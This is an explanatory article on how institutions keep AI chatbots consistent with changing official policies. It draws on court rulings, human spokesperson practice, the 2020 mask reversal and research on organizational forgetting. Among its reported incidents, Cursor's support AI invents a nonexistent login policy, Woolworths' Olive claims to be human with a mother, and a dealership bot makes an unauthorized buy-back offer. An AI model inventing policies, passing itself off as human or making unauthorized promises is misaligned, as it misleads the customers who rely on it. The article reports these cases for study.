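# Keeping AI representatives consistent with an institution's changing official positions

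## What is an AI representative, and what counts as contradicting the institution?

An AI representative is an AI system that an institution has set up to speak or act for it in dealings with outsiders. Examples are the chat window on an airline's website, the software that replies to a shop's customer emails and the agent that processes refund requests. People use these systems to learn what the institution charges, what it allows and what it will do for them. When the institution changes any of these, the system's answers have to change too, or the public will get two versions of the same policy.

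The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had given "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the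 chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and it relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for the whole site.

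The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that a loss resulted. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline never explained why the page titled "Bereavement travel" deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

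The Moffatt decision does not establish that Air Canada's chatbot used generative AI, meaning software that composes new text, though people often cite it as a generative AI case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes a spokesperson who said it was developed before generative AI became available. *A Word of Caution*, a note from the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the chatbot matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the decision explains so little about the negligence itself. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was inaccurate.

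### Rulings since Moffatt

A German court has since dealt with a chatbot that did use AI. Aesthetify, which sells beauty treatments, had one on its website. When visitors asked about the company's two managing directors, the chatbot said both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds a specialist qualification. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim. According to the law firm Härting, the court reasoned that the chatbot is not a third party and that its answers count as the company's own conduct, because the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The company had shown that influence when it adjusted the chatbot after the first complaint and the false answers stopped.

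Aesthetify also told the court that its supplier had given the chatbot only the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, none of which contained the false claim. The court rejected this argument, holding that responsibility does not depend on the data behind the chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as open to appeal before the Federal Court of Justice as of June 2026.

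In June 2026, a Munich court also rejected the argument that customers can check for themselves, and held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, the ruling was a temporary injunction concerning false claims about two publishers. It therefore bears more on who is responsible for an AI system's words than on how a company's own policies reach its customers.

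A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, got a false campus address, and objected. The app replied that it would pay 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong, and suggested that the user sue. The user did, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system has no legal standing to express intent and that the developer had not authorized it to do so on the company's behalf. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone creates no liability. The ruling conflicts with Moffatt less than it first appears to, because the Hangzhou app answered questions on any subject and was wrong about another institution's campus, whereas Air Canada's chatbot answered on the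 airline's behalf about its own fares.

DLA Piper found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability. In Britain, under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

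The law here still rests on only a small-claims decision, a judgment open to appeal and a temporary injunction. DLA Piper suspects that courts are moving towards what is in effect strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it took care. Moffatt does not expressly go that far, since it rests on a failure to take care, and Sookman's point about testing would matter a good deal if a better-prepared company were sued. Either way, a business that puts a chatbot on its own website should expect to be held responsible for what it tells customers.

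### Where the answers come from

Most new AI representatives run on a language model, a program that writes text by choosing likely next words. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that during training, the model analyses a vast body of text and learns how probable it is that one word follows another. Nothing in that process checks accuracy, so a fluent answer can be false. What the model learns this way, called its trained knowledge, stays fixed until somebody trains the model again. It therefore doesn't include a policy that an institution adopted last week, and may well still include the one it dropped.

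Operators therefore give the model outside material. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation. Aesthetify's repair included one such instruction, to respond neutrally to questions about specialist status, backed by a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. A knowledge base is the collection of documents, such as policy pages, price lists and manuals, that the AI representative should answer from. Grounding means making the model base its answers on supplied documents instead of its trained knowledge, usually with a search step that picks the relevant passages.

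If Aesthetify described its system correctly, the error its chatbot made was not in its knowledge base. One case cannot show how often that happens, but it does show that accurate documents do not guarantee accurate answers.

### An official position as a record

Judging whether an answer contradicts the institution requires knowing the institution's position. An official position is a statement of policy, rule or view that someone with the authority to speak for the institution has adopted. It can be thought of as a record with five fields, filled in here for an imaginary shop that is shortening its returns period from 60 days to 30.

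| Field | What it settles | The shop's new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who adopted it, and with what authority | Head of customer service |
| Content | What the rule or view is | Refund within 30 days, with receipt |
| Scope | Whom and what it covers | Online purchases made on or after 1 March |
| Starting date | When it begins to apply | 1 March |
| End date | When it stops applying | Open, until a later rule replaces it |

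The position in force is the one that applies at the moment of the answer. A superseded position is one that a later position has replaced. Dates alone do not always show which position is in force. A customer who asks on 5 March about a coat bought on 20 February still has 60 days, because the new rule does not cover that purchase. An AI representative that always followed the newest document would give this customer the wrong answer.

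Few institutions write their policies down with all five fields, and outsiders rarely see the policies that have them. This was part of Air Canada's difficulty. The airline treated its web page as the record and the chatbot's text as a faulty copy, but a customer saw two pieces of text on the same website and nothing to show which took precedence.

### Ways of contradicting it

A contradiction is an answer that conflicts with the institution's official position at the time, or with another answer to the same question under the same position. Contradictions have several causes, which need different fixes.

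The AI representative may state a superseded position. For example, the shop's chatbot still gives 60 days to someone who bought a coat on 3 March. This error is hard to spot because the answer was right for years and somebody at the shop once approved it. If McMillan's guess about an outdated script is correct, Moffatt is also an example of this error.

An AI representative may also invent a position. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the company Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, recounts what followed. Users who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. The email, as eWeek quotes it, presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Users posted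 about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions before the cofounder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy". A bug in how the software managed sessions had caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

Sam's users had little chance of catching the error. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy looks exactly like a real one when it arrives through the company's own support channel. There was also no old document to correct or delete. The system needed a way to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person, when no official position covered it.

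An accurate answer can still mislead if it leaves out a condition that changes the outcome. For example, "Yes, you can return the coat for a refund" misleads a customer who has thrown away the receipt if it doesn't mention that the shop requires one. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to consider what their agents say and what they leave out. Human staff leave things out as well. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate bereavement fare, but the tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it after travelling.

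An AI representative's answers can also conflict with each other. For example, two customers might ask a shop's representative on the same afternoon whether a sale item is returnable, and one is told yes and the other no. If the policy is clear, at least one answer is wrong. If the policy is vague, both answers might be defensible, but the shop has still treated two people differently under the same rule. Detecting these conflicts requires comparing conversations.

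Finally, the AI representative may promise something that the institution has not authorized. In June 2026 Quinn, the chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered to buy a customer's used car for C$27,162.79, the amount the customer still owed on it. A sales manager cited by The Drive said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the debt for the price the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership withdrew the offer. No court ruled on the matter, but the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records that the dealership honoured the offer after media attention.

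A promise raises a legal question that a wrong description does not, because it may create a new obligation. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on agency law, argues that businesses should be liable for the promises their customer-service chatbots make. Its title refers to apparent authority, the doctrine that an institution must keep an agent's promise if the institution's own conduct gave outsiders good reason to think the agent was authorized to make it. The Hangzhou court's reasoning points the other way, because the court denied that an AI system can act as anyone's agent.

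### Consistency is not truth

Whether an answer matches the institution's position is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a health agency's published advice rests on a study that later research has overturned. Until the agency revises the advice, an AI representative that repeats it is consistent with the agency's position but gives incorrect medical information. If the representative instead presents the newer research as the agency's view, its medical information is correct, but it misstates the agency's position.

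For many questions, an answer that matches the institution's position is also true, because the institution makes it true by adopting it. A shop's returns period is 30 days because the shop has decided so. But a position can be false when it describes something the institution does not control, such as a doctor's qualifications or the law. A shop might adopt a policy of no refunds on sale items, including faulty ones. A chatbot that repeated this policy to British customers would be consistent with the shop but would misstate their statutory rights. The Competition and Markets Authority expects an AI agent to respect those rights as well as the shop's own terms. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the shop's documents would not reveal the error, because the documents contain it too.

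## How do institutions keep human spokespeople to a position that changes?

Human spokespeople can also state an old policy, invent one or leave out a condition. Institutions try to prevent this through message discipline, a procedure that sets who may speak, what they may say and who must approve it first. Its main tool is the line to take, approved wording that every spokesperson must keep to on a given subject. For the imaginary shop that is shortening its returns period, the line might read: "Customers can return online purchases made on or after 1 March within 30 days, with a receipt. Earlier purchases keep the 60-day period." Below it, a press officer would add answers to likely follow-up questions, such as why the shop made the change and how it treats gifts.

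Much of this procedure is written down. Britain's Government Communication Service, the professional body for government press officers and other communications staff, publishes guidance for its members. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, has a manual called *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (CERC).

### Who may speak, and who approves the words

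The planning chapter of the CDC's *CERC* (2014) advises organizations to name spokespeople and backups before a crisis starts, choosing them for ability and availability, not solely for their position. It also recommends refreshing their training often and putting in writing who releases what, when and how. The agency's training slides, *CERC Spokesperson*, tell spokespeople to "be your organization, then be yourself", to keep personal opinions out of it and to assume that nothing is off the record. Similarly, British civil servants must clear material for publication in advance, according to a Civil Service spokesman quoted by Press Gazette.

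Spokespeople work from text drafted in advance. In *Modern Media Operations* (2017, updated 2021), the Government Communication Service asks media officers to prepare a press notice, a core script and a pack of questions and answers for an announcement, and to provide lines to take on contentious issues. Other communications teams then use the agreed press notice as their core text. Departments also share their responses with the Prime Minister's office before the lobby, the regular briefing for political journalists, so that a department and the Prime Minister's office don't give different answers on the same day. The guide leaves the operational detail to each department.

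The American manual, from the CDC, is more specific about clearance, the step in which named people approve a text before release. It calls for three approvers. A communication director looks after the organization's reputation, a policy director checks that the text does not contradict the organization's policy, and a separate subject matter expert checks the facts. Lawyers review the text only if the subject has specific legal implications. Other people may comment but may not delay the release.

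Clearance takes time, and the manual treats the conflict between speed and accuracy as basic to the job. It recommends getting all three approvers into one room with the door closed and no phones. If that isn't possible, a staff member should take each approver a copy, wait while they read it, and ask whether they would be comfortable seeing the text as a headline. Organizations can save time by clearing as much text as possible in advance, but someone still has to check that it suits the crisis.

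### Dating a line and withdrawing it

The CDC's template for answering early inquiries opens by stating that the spokesperson is authorized to give out the information below. It then has spaces for the date, the time and the approver's name. These correspond to the starting date and issuer in the five-field record of an official position, but the heading has no space for an end date.

That omission is typical of both manuals, which give far more attention to releasing text than to withdrawing it. The CDC calls keeping the crisis plan current the most important communication duty an organization can assign, but it means the plan as a whole, which it expects staff to review about once a year. An organization withdraws an individual line mainly by issuing a new one, because a press officer who has read this morning's line knows not to use yesterday's, even if yesterday's is still in the folder.

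A shared record of public statements helps too. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the CDC began recording its press conferences, transcribing them quickly and putting the recordings and transcripts online. In 2014, its staff still used its press conference transcripts to write other material, such as answers to frequently asked questions. If a director changed the position at a press conference, the people writing the website could see the exact words.

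### Holding statements and questions outside the lines

A holding statement is a short approved text that an institution uses while it works out its position or gathers facts. The Government Communication Service tells media officers to produce one at the start of a crisis, along with key questions and answers. The CDC supplies ready-made examples, such as "We're preparing a statement on that now", followed by an offer to send it in about two hours. A holding statement commits the institution to very little, so the eventual position is unlikely to contradict it.

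Reporters eventually ask questions that the lines do not cover. The manual tells the spokesperson to provide only cleared information and not to speculate, and it suggests saying "I'm not the authority on this subject" and having a named expert call back. If nobody has the answer yet, the spokesperson can describe how the organization is trying to find it. The training slides list "no comment" as a pitfall. To follow any of this advice, the spokesperson must recognize that the lines do not cover the question.

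Principle also limits how far spokespeople may go to stay on message. The British rules forbid members of the Government Communication Service to oversell policies or otherwise mislead the public. When a minister's statutory decision directly affects individuals or groups, members should, under the service's propriety guidance (2020), give an objective account that avoids "inaccuracy, inconsistency or bias".

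### The mask reversal of spring 2020

The CDC already had its manual when it changed its advice on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter, "STOP BUYING MASKS!" His reasons were that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus and that healthcare workers needed them, according to The Hill's *Surgeon general*. He linked to CDC guidance, which recommended medical masks for people with symptoms but not for healthy people trying to protect themselves.

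Shortly before the change, the White House task force still had no settled position. *White House debates broad mask use for COVID-19*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the CDC and senior health advisers had gone back and forth in their recommendations. The task force's coordinator, Deborah Birx, was warning that masks should not give people a false sense of security. By 2 April newspapers were describing the draft guidance, according to KFF Health News' summary of that day's coverage, *After Much Debate, White House Will Recommend Americans Wear Cloth Masks*. The public therefore heard about the new position before anyone had officially adopted it.

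The CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings*, announced on 3 April, cites recent studies showing that people without symptoms could transmit the virus. "In light of this new evidence", it recommends cloth coverings in public places where people have trouble keeping their distance, such as grocery stores and pharmacies. It reserves surgical masks and N-95 respirators for medical workers. It does not mention that the agency had previously advised healthy people against masks.

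At the White House briefing that day, Trump stated the recommendation accurately, stressed that it was voluntary and added, "I don't think I'm going to be doing it" (Trump, 2020, *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing*). When a reporter asked why, he said he couldn't see himself greeting presidents and kings in a mask. Adams then acknowledged that the mask guidance had been "confusing to the American people". Good Morning America reports that Adams attributed the reversal to the new evidence on transmission without symptoms.

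The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The February guidance was about medical masks protecting the wearer, while the April guidance was about cloth coverings protecting everyone else. By April, people who felt well had a reason to cover their faces that they hadn't had before. The web page could have explained this in two sentences, but it didn't, so readers who remembered the Surgeon General's message in capital letters had to reconcile the two positions themselves.

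The old advice also stayed in circulation. On 27 April, more than three weeks after the change, a Facebook post presented it as the CDC's current recommendation, according to Kertscher's fact-check, *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public* (2020). Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) reports that Adams's statements from February and March were spreading again in April and May. The CDC had reason to expect this, because the chapter on the psychology of a crisis in its own manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2012), has sections headed "We hold on to current beliefs" and "We believe the first message".

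Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, disputes that new evidence explains the change. Sandman (2020), in *Muddled COVID-19 Messaging*, argues that experts knew by early February that infected people who did not feel very sick were spreading the virus. He says officials called masks useless because they feared hospital shortages and a false sense of security, then reversed themselves without apology. He exaggerates when he calls the transmission data "many months old", because the disease was first reported about three months before the change and two of the seven studies on the CDC's page had come out in the week before it. But the page also lists a German case report from January, so some of the evidence was old. His accusation that officials lied is harder to assess, because he infers what they believed and cites no internal documents.

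### What the reversal cost

People followed the new advice to wear masks, at least at first. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020) uses a national survey of 3,933 Americans that was already under way when the announcement came. It compares answers from 3 and 4 April with answers from the three days after. The share who reported wearing a mask in public rose from 49% to 61%, after adjustment for differences between the two groups. Without the adjustment, the rise would be 21 points instead of 12, because only 448 people answered in the later period and they differed from the earlier group in income, race, party and region. The rise was larger among people who trusted infectious disease experts. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether trust itself fell.

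*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants read four short passages about COVID-19 guidance. One group read that officials had advised against masks "months ago" and now recommended them. The other group read that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. Both versions were defensible in late 2020, when the experiment took place, depending on which month one had in mind. The groups differed in whether they noticed a change.

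In a first study with 300 Canadians and Americans, reminders of change lowered the perceived expertise of public health authorities by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their perceived trustworthiness dropped less, and that drop was just short of statistical significance. A second study, with 1,399 Americans, tested a remedy. Before the passages, half the participants read a 98-word message explaining that scientific knowledge improves over time, so officials who always follow the best evidence will change their recommendations.

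| Average rating of public health authorities (1 to 7) | Passages stressing consistency | Passages stressing change |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, no advance message | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, with advance message | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Expertise, no advance message | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, with advance message | 5.01 | 5.09 |

The message removed the penalty for change, but when the passages stressed consistency, participants who had read it rated the authorities' expertise lower than those who had not. An institution that keeps announcing that it may change its position could therefore lose some credibility if it never does. Gretton and colleagues point out that the message came from researchers, and that the public might dismiss the same words from an official as an excuse. Because every participant read about either change or consistency, the experiment cannot show whether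 change hurts authorities or consistency helps them.

Explaining a change afterwards can also help. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 2012) reports survey experiments about a president who publicly threatens to use military force and then does not. Respondents punished the president less for backing down if he justified it with new information. This suggests that the CDC was right to give new evidence as its reason. The benefit presumably depends on people believing the reason, so Sandman's accusation would be damaging if it were correct.

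Sandman advises warning people early and loudly that the guidance will change. He praises David Heymann of the World Health Organization, who in 2003 compared the response to SARS, then a new disease, to building a boat while sailing in it. Such a warning also makes it easier for the institution to correct itself. Sandman describes sitting in meetings where officials learned that a public statement was wrong and decided to keep repeating it for fear of seeming to flip-flop.

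### Should an institution speak with one voice?

Those meetings bear on an older dispute over how far an institution should go to make its representatives sound alike. The case for a single voice is strongest in an emergency. The CDC tells planners to make sure officials and experts "speak with one voice", and warns that conflicting messages can severely damage an organization's credibility. In marketing and public relations, proponents of integrated communication extend the idea to ordinary times, arguing that an organization should coordinate everything it publishes so that every audience gets the same message from every channel. In *The Quiet Revolution* (2004), the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that a central bank whose officials all say different things may in effect have no voice at all, because listeners cannot tell which statement indicates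 what the bank will do.

Critics doubt that uniformity is always worth having. Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that organizations often gain from leaving a statement open to several readings. People who disagree about details can support the same broad goal, and the organization can change what it does without renouncing what it said. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and George Cheney question in *Corporate Communications* (2008) whether an organization can speak with a single voice, since it contains many groups with different views and audiences interpret its messages in their own ways. Strict enforcement can also make an organization slower to hear dissent and adapt.

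Sandman gives an example of that last danger. Early in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the CDC said that children and young people were the most vulnerable group and should get vaccines first. By his account, the agency soon learned that people aged 50 to 64 were far more vulnerable but kept to its original message. Its spokespeople would have been consistent with each other and with the official position, but wrong about who was most vulnerable.

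Central banks offer a way to test the dispute, because financial markets react within minutes to what their officials say. In *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members* (2007), Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher compared the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. They collected committee members' public statements from news reports, starting in 1999, and classified each as pointing towards higher interest rates, lower rates or neither, so that they could measure how far members of the same committee contradicted each other. They then looked at how well markets predicted each bank's decisions and how strongly markets responded to the statements.

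Federal Reserve officials voiced their individual views in public but mostly voted together. Bank of England officials sounded alike in public but often split in the vote. European Central Bank officials were collegial in both. Markets predicted the Federal Reserve's and the European Central Bank's decisions about equally well and responded about equally to their statements, although the Federal Reserve should have done worse if Blinder's warning held generally. Ehrmann and Fratzscher concluded that there may be no single best approach.

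Three banks are a small sample, and they differ in much besides communication. Their listeners are also unusual, because a bond trader knows who made a remark, how that person tends to vote and when the committee will settle the matter. A shop's customer who wants to know how long the returns period is has no such knowledge of the staff, and strategic ambiguity is little use to that customer either. The critics have a good case for broad statements of values, but the argument for one clear answer seems much stronger for rules that people act on.

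### What carries over to an AI representative

An institution can use most of the same paperwork for an AI representative with little change. Somebody with authority can approve each text before it enters the knowledge base, and record its scope and starting date. The AI representative can give a holding statement while a policy is under review. When a rule changes, it can say so and give the reason, which the experiments suggest is better than presenting the new rule without mentioning the old one. The end date, which the CDC's template leaves out, matters more for an AI representative than for a human spokesperson, because a language model that receives both the old and new positions can't remember a briefing about which one to use.

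The volume of questions is a bigger difficulty. A press office prepares for the questions journalists are likely to ask, and the same few tend to recur. A chatbot on a public website takes questions from anyone, at any hour and in any wording, and many combine circumstances that no drafter foresaw. Restricting the chatbot to fixed, approved text would control the wording but leave most of those questions unanswered.

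An AI representative runs in many copies at once, each holding a separate conversation. Copies that share one set of instructions can all receive a correction together, whereas staff in a human press office can miss an update. The copies also share any mistake in those instructions. When a human spokesperson misstates a policy at a press conference, colleagues and reporters hear it and somebody usually objects. A chatbot may repeat a mistake to thousands of customers in separate conversations, with no colleague listening.

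The hardest part to transfer to AI is the rule for questions the approved lines don't cover. A trained press officer usually knows when she has run out of approved material, and so calls an expert. A language model can write an answer without a policy to base it on, and does not reliably detect that the policy is missing. When Cursor customers were losing their logins, the company's AI support agent had no policy that explained why, but answered as though it did. A press officer with no line on the problem would probably have asked an engineer.

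## How do organizations lose track of their own positions?

An institution can keep its message consistent only if it knows what its current position is and where to find it. In practice, different versions of that position may exist in a database, a manual and several employees' heads. Management researchers use the term organizational memory for everything an organization retains from its past and can use in present decisions. In the standard account, *Organizational Memory* (1991), James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson argued that an organization keeps what it knows in several separate stores, which they called retention bins: its people, its culture, its procedures, its structure of roles, the physical workplace, and archives outside the organization.

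In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson note that this list omits internal archives such as databases and paper files, and assume this was an oversight. Kluge (2023), in *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, counts digital storage as a separate bin. With that addition, the imaginary shop's old 60-day rule could survive in at least seven places.

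| Store | Where the 60-day rule survives |
|---|---|
| People | Sales staff who have quoted it for years |
| Culture | A shared belief that the shop is relaxed about returns |
| Procedures | Till software that accepts returns up to day 60 |
| Roles | A supervisor whose job is to approve returns after day 60 |
| Workplace | A sign above the returns counter |
| Outside archives | News articles, customer forums, old receipts |
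| Internal archives | Web pages, email templates, the chatbot's knowledge base |

Walsh and Ungson described three processes, each of which can fail. Acquisition fails if the head of customer service announces the 30-day rule in a meeting and nobody writes it down. Retention fails if someone overwrites the file, or if the one employee who knew the exceptions leaves. Retrieval fails if the new rule is in the manual but a cashier answers from habit. Any of these failures could leave a chatbot still quoting 60 days, and loading the new policy again would fix only some of them.

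Ackerman and Halverson saw people work with such scattered stores during an 18-month study of a telephone hotline at a Silicon Valley company, where agents answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policies. An agent had 45 to 60 seconds to start forming an answer. At the start of one call, about an employee whose eye-care provider had no record of her coverage, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scratch paper. Sticky notes covered the agent's cubicle, and correcting the main database would not have corrected them. Agents also asked each other, and they gave many answers from memory because the questions tended to repeat.

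### Forgetting by accident and on purpose

Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, defines organizational forgetting as the unintentional loss of knowledge or practices that an organization once had, and uses "organizational amnesia" for a lasting inability to retain critical knowledge or practices. Other researchers also count deliberate forgetting. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, developed a theory of why organizations forget from case studies of learning in strategic alliances between companies from different countries. A companion article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, sorts forgetting into four types by whether it is accidental or intentional and whether the knowledge is entrenched or new. The examples below apply these types to the shop.

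| | Entrenched knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Memory decay: nobody recalls why the shop excluded sale items | Failure to capture: the 30-day rule never reaches the manual |
| Intentional | Unlearning: the shop gets rid of the 60-day rule | Avoiding bad habits: the shop rejects a practice it picked up from a partner |

A shop that changes its returns period has to record the new rule and remove the old one. However well it records the new rule, both will stay in circulation if it doesn't remove the old one. Institutions seem more likely to neglect the removal, because they assign someone to announce a new policy but often nobody to find the old one.

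The idea of unlearning goes back to Bo Hedberg's *How Organizations Learn and Unlearn* (1981). Howells and Scholderer object that the psychology experiments Hedberg cited concern extinction, the fading of a learned response, which is much simpler than anything that happens in a company. They find no evidence for a separate process that deletes old knowledge to make room for new learning. Kluge and Gronau report this criticism in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* (2018) and avoid the word "unlearning" because of it.

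People rarely lose a memory entirely, but they stop recalling it when nothing around them prompts it. Kluge and Gronau therefore advise organizations to remove the prompts for an old routine instead, such as signs, order forms and software screens. After new prompts replace the old ones, employees can still slip back for a while, but eventually only the new routine comes to mind. If old and new prompts are present together, employees have to choose between the routines, and their choice depends on how clearly and consistently the organization pushes them towards the new one. An organization can also make the old routine technically impossible, for example by programming the till to block a return on day 31 for any purchase under the new rule.

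Some experiments on individuals support this. In two studies of a simulated air traffic control task, with 66 and 105 participants, people learned one set of rules and then had to apply another. Those told to forget the old rules did better than those told to remember them and those told only to learn the new ones. In a smaller study of 16 people on a production line, participants kept making the same errors after a step had changed. Kluge's review covers all three studies, along with interviews and observation in the British fire service, where obsolete knowledge persisted in anecdotes and firefighters gave up old practices only once they trusted the new ones.

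The evidence about whole organizations is weaker. Of the 31 studies that Kluge reviews, 15 look at organizations and three at teams, mostly through one-off surveys or in-depth interviews. These methods can show that companies that discard old routines also innovate more, but not which causes which. Removing old prompts is still sensible, since a cashier working under an old sign that says 60 days can reasonably tell customers 60 days.

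### Old text in a knowledge base

A chatbot can keep giving out information that is no longer true. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes chatbots that community colleges use to answer questions about admissions, financial aid and campus services. When reporters asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot who the college's president was, it named Alberto Román, who had left the previous year to become chancellor of the Los Angeles college district. It also gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office.

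Staff at the college presumably knew who the president was, but the chatbot relied on a library of frequently asked questions, which staff at the district's nine colleges maintain by hand and review at least once or twice a year. The library duplicated facts that the colleges also kept elsewhere, and nobody corrected it when a new president was appointed. If a fact changes at a random point between reviews, and the next review catches the error, the chatbot will be wrong for three to six months on average. The district's colleges average 5,000 to 7,000 chatbot interactions a month.

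Santa Monica College also used a hand-loaded library before moving to a system built on ChatGPT that answers from the college's website. Staff update the website regularly. The chatbot answered most of the reporters' questions but initially left out the campus wellness center when they asked about mental health counseling. Esau Tovar, the college's dean of enrollment services, says the chatbot's accuracy depends on how current and complete the website is.

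Removing a copy helps because staff who correct the website no longer have to correct the library as well. The comparison can't show how much it helped, because Santa Monica also has a different supplier and maintains its site carefully, and The Markup gives no count of right and wrong answers. The Los Angeles district planned to make a similar change as early as late spring 2026. Its new chatbot would also depend on websites, and one East Los Angeles student recalled finding broken pages on the college's site.

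In February 2026 a customer phoned Woolworths, one of Australia's largest supermarket chains, to reschedule a delivery and gave a date of birth to Olive, the company's AI assistant. Olive responded with old text saying that its mother was born in the same year. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) treats such anecdotes as an example of generative AI without proper safeguards, and notes that Woolworths had announced an upgrade to Google's Gemini in January.

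The company gave a different explanation. According to eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, a spokesperson said that a team member had written some responses about birthdays several years earlier, as "a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers", and that Woolworths had since removed them. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" in an old decision tree, which uses fixed rules to select prewritten replies.

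The customer's story fits the company's account, because the anecdote came straight after the date of birth. CX Today also reports that the Gemini version was due to reach customers later in 2026, which makes the new model a less likely cause. But the company's statement covers only replies about birthdays, and another user described Olive claiming to be a real person and recalling its mother's angry voice. It is unclear whether the same script produced all of these replies. Gal treats Olive's wrong prices as a separate problem, which can arise when a language model has no reliable connection to live price data.

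The joke about a mother's birthday shows how long approved text can last, even though it was not an official position. Olive dates from 2018, and it was still giving customers the joke one employee had written years earlier while the chief executive was presenting the assistant's next version to investors. A returns policy in the same script could have lasted as long and drawn far less attention, since customers do not post on Reddit about answers that sound normal.

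Old and new statements can also remain in the same collection. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Sina Semnani and colleagues measured how often facts in Wikipedia conflict. They took a random sample of facts, used a language model to search for conflicting passages, and had people check the results. At least 3.3% of facts in the English edition contradicted another fact in it. The true figure could be higher because the search can miss conflicts. An institution's knowledge base is smaller than Wikipedia and has an owner who can settle disputes, but it has far fewer readers looking for mistakes, so its rate could be higher or lower.

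### Shared memory for AI agents

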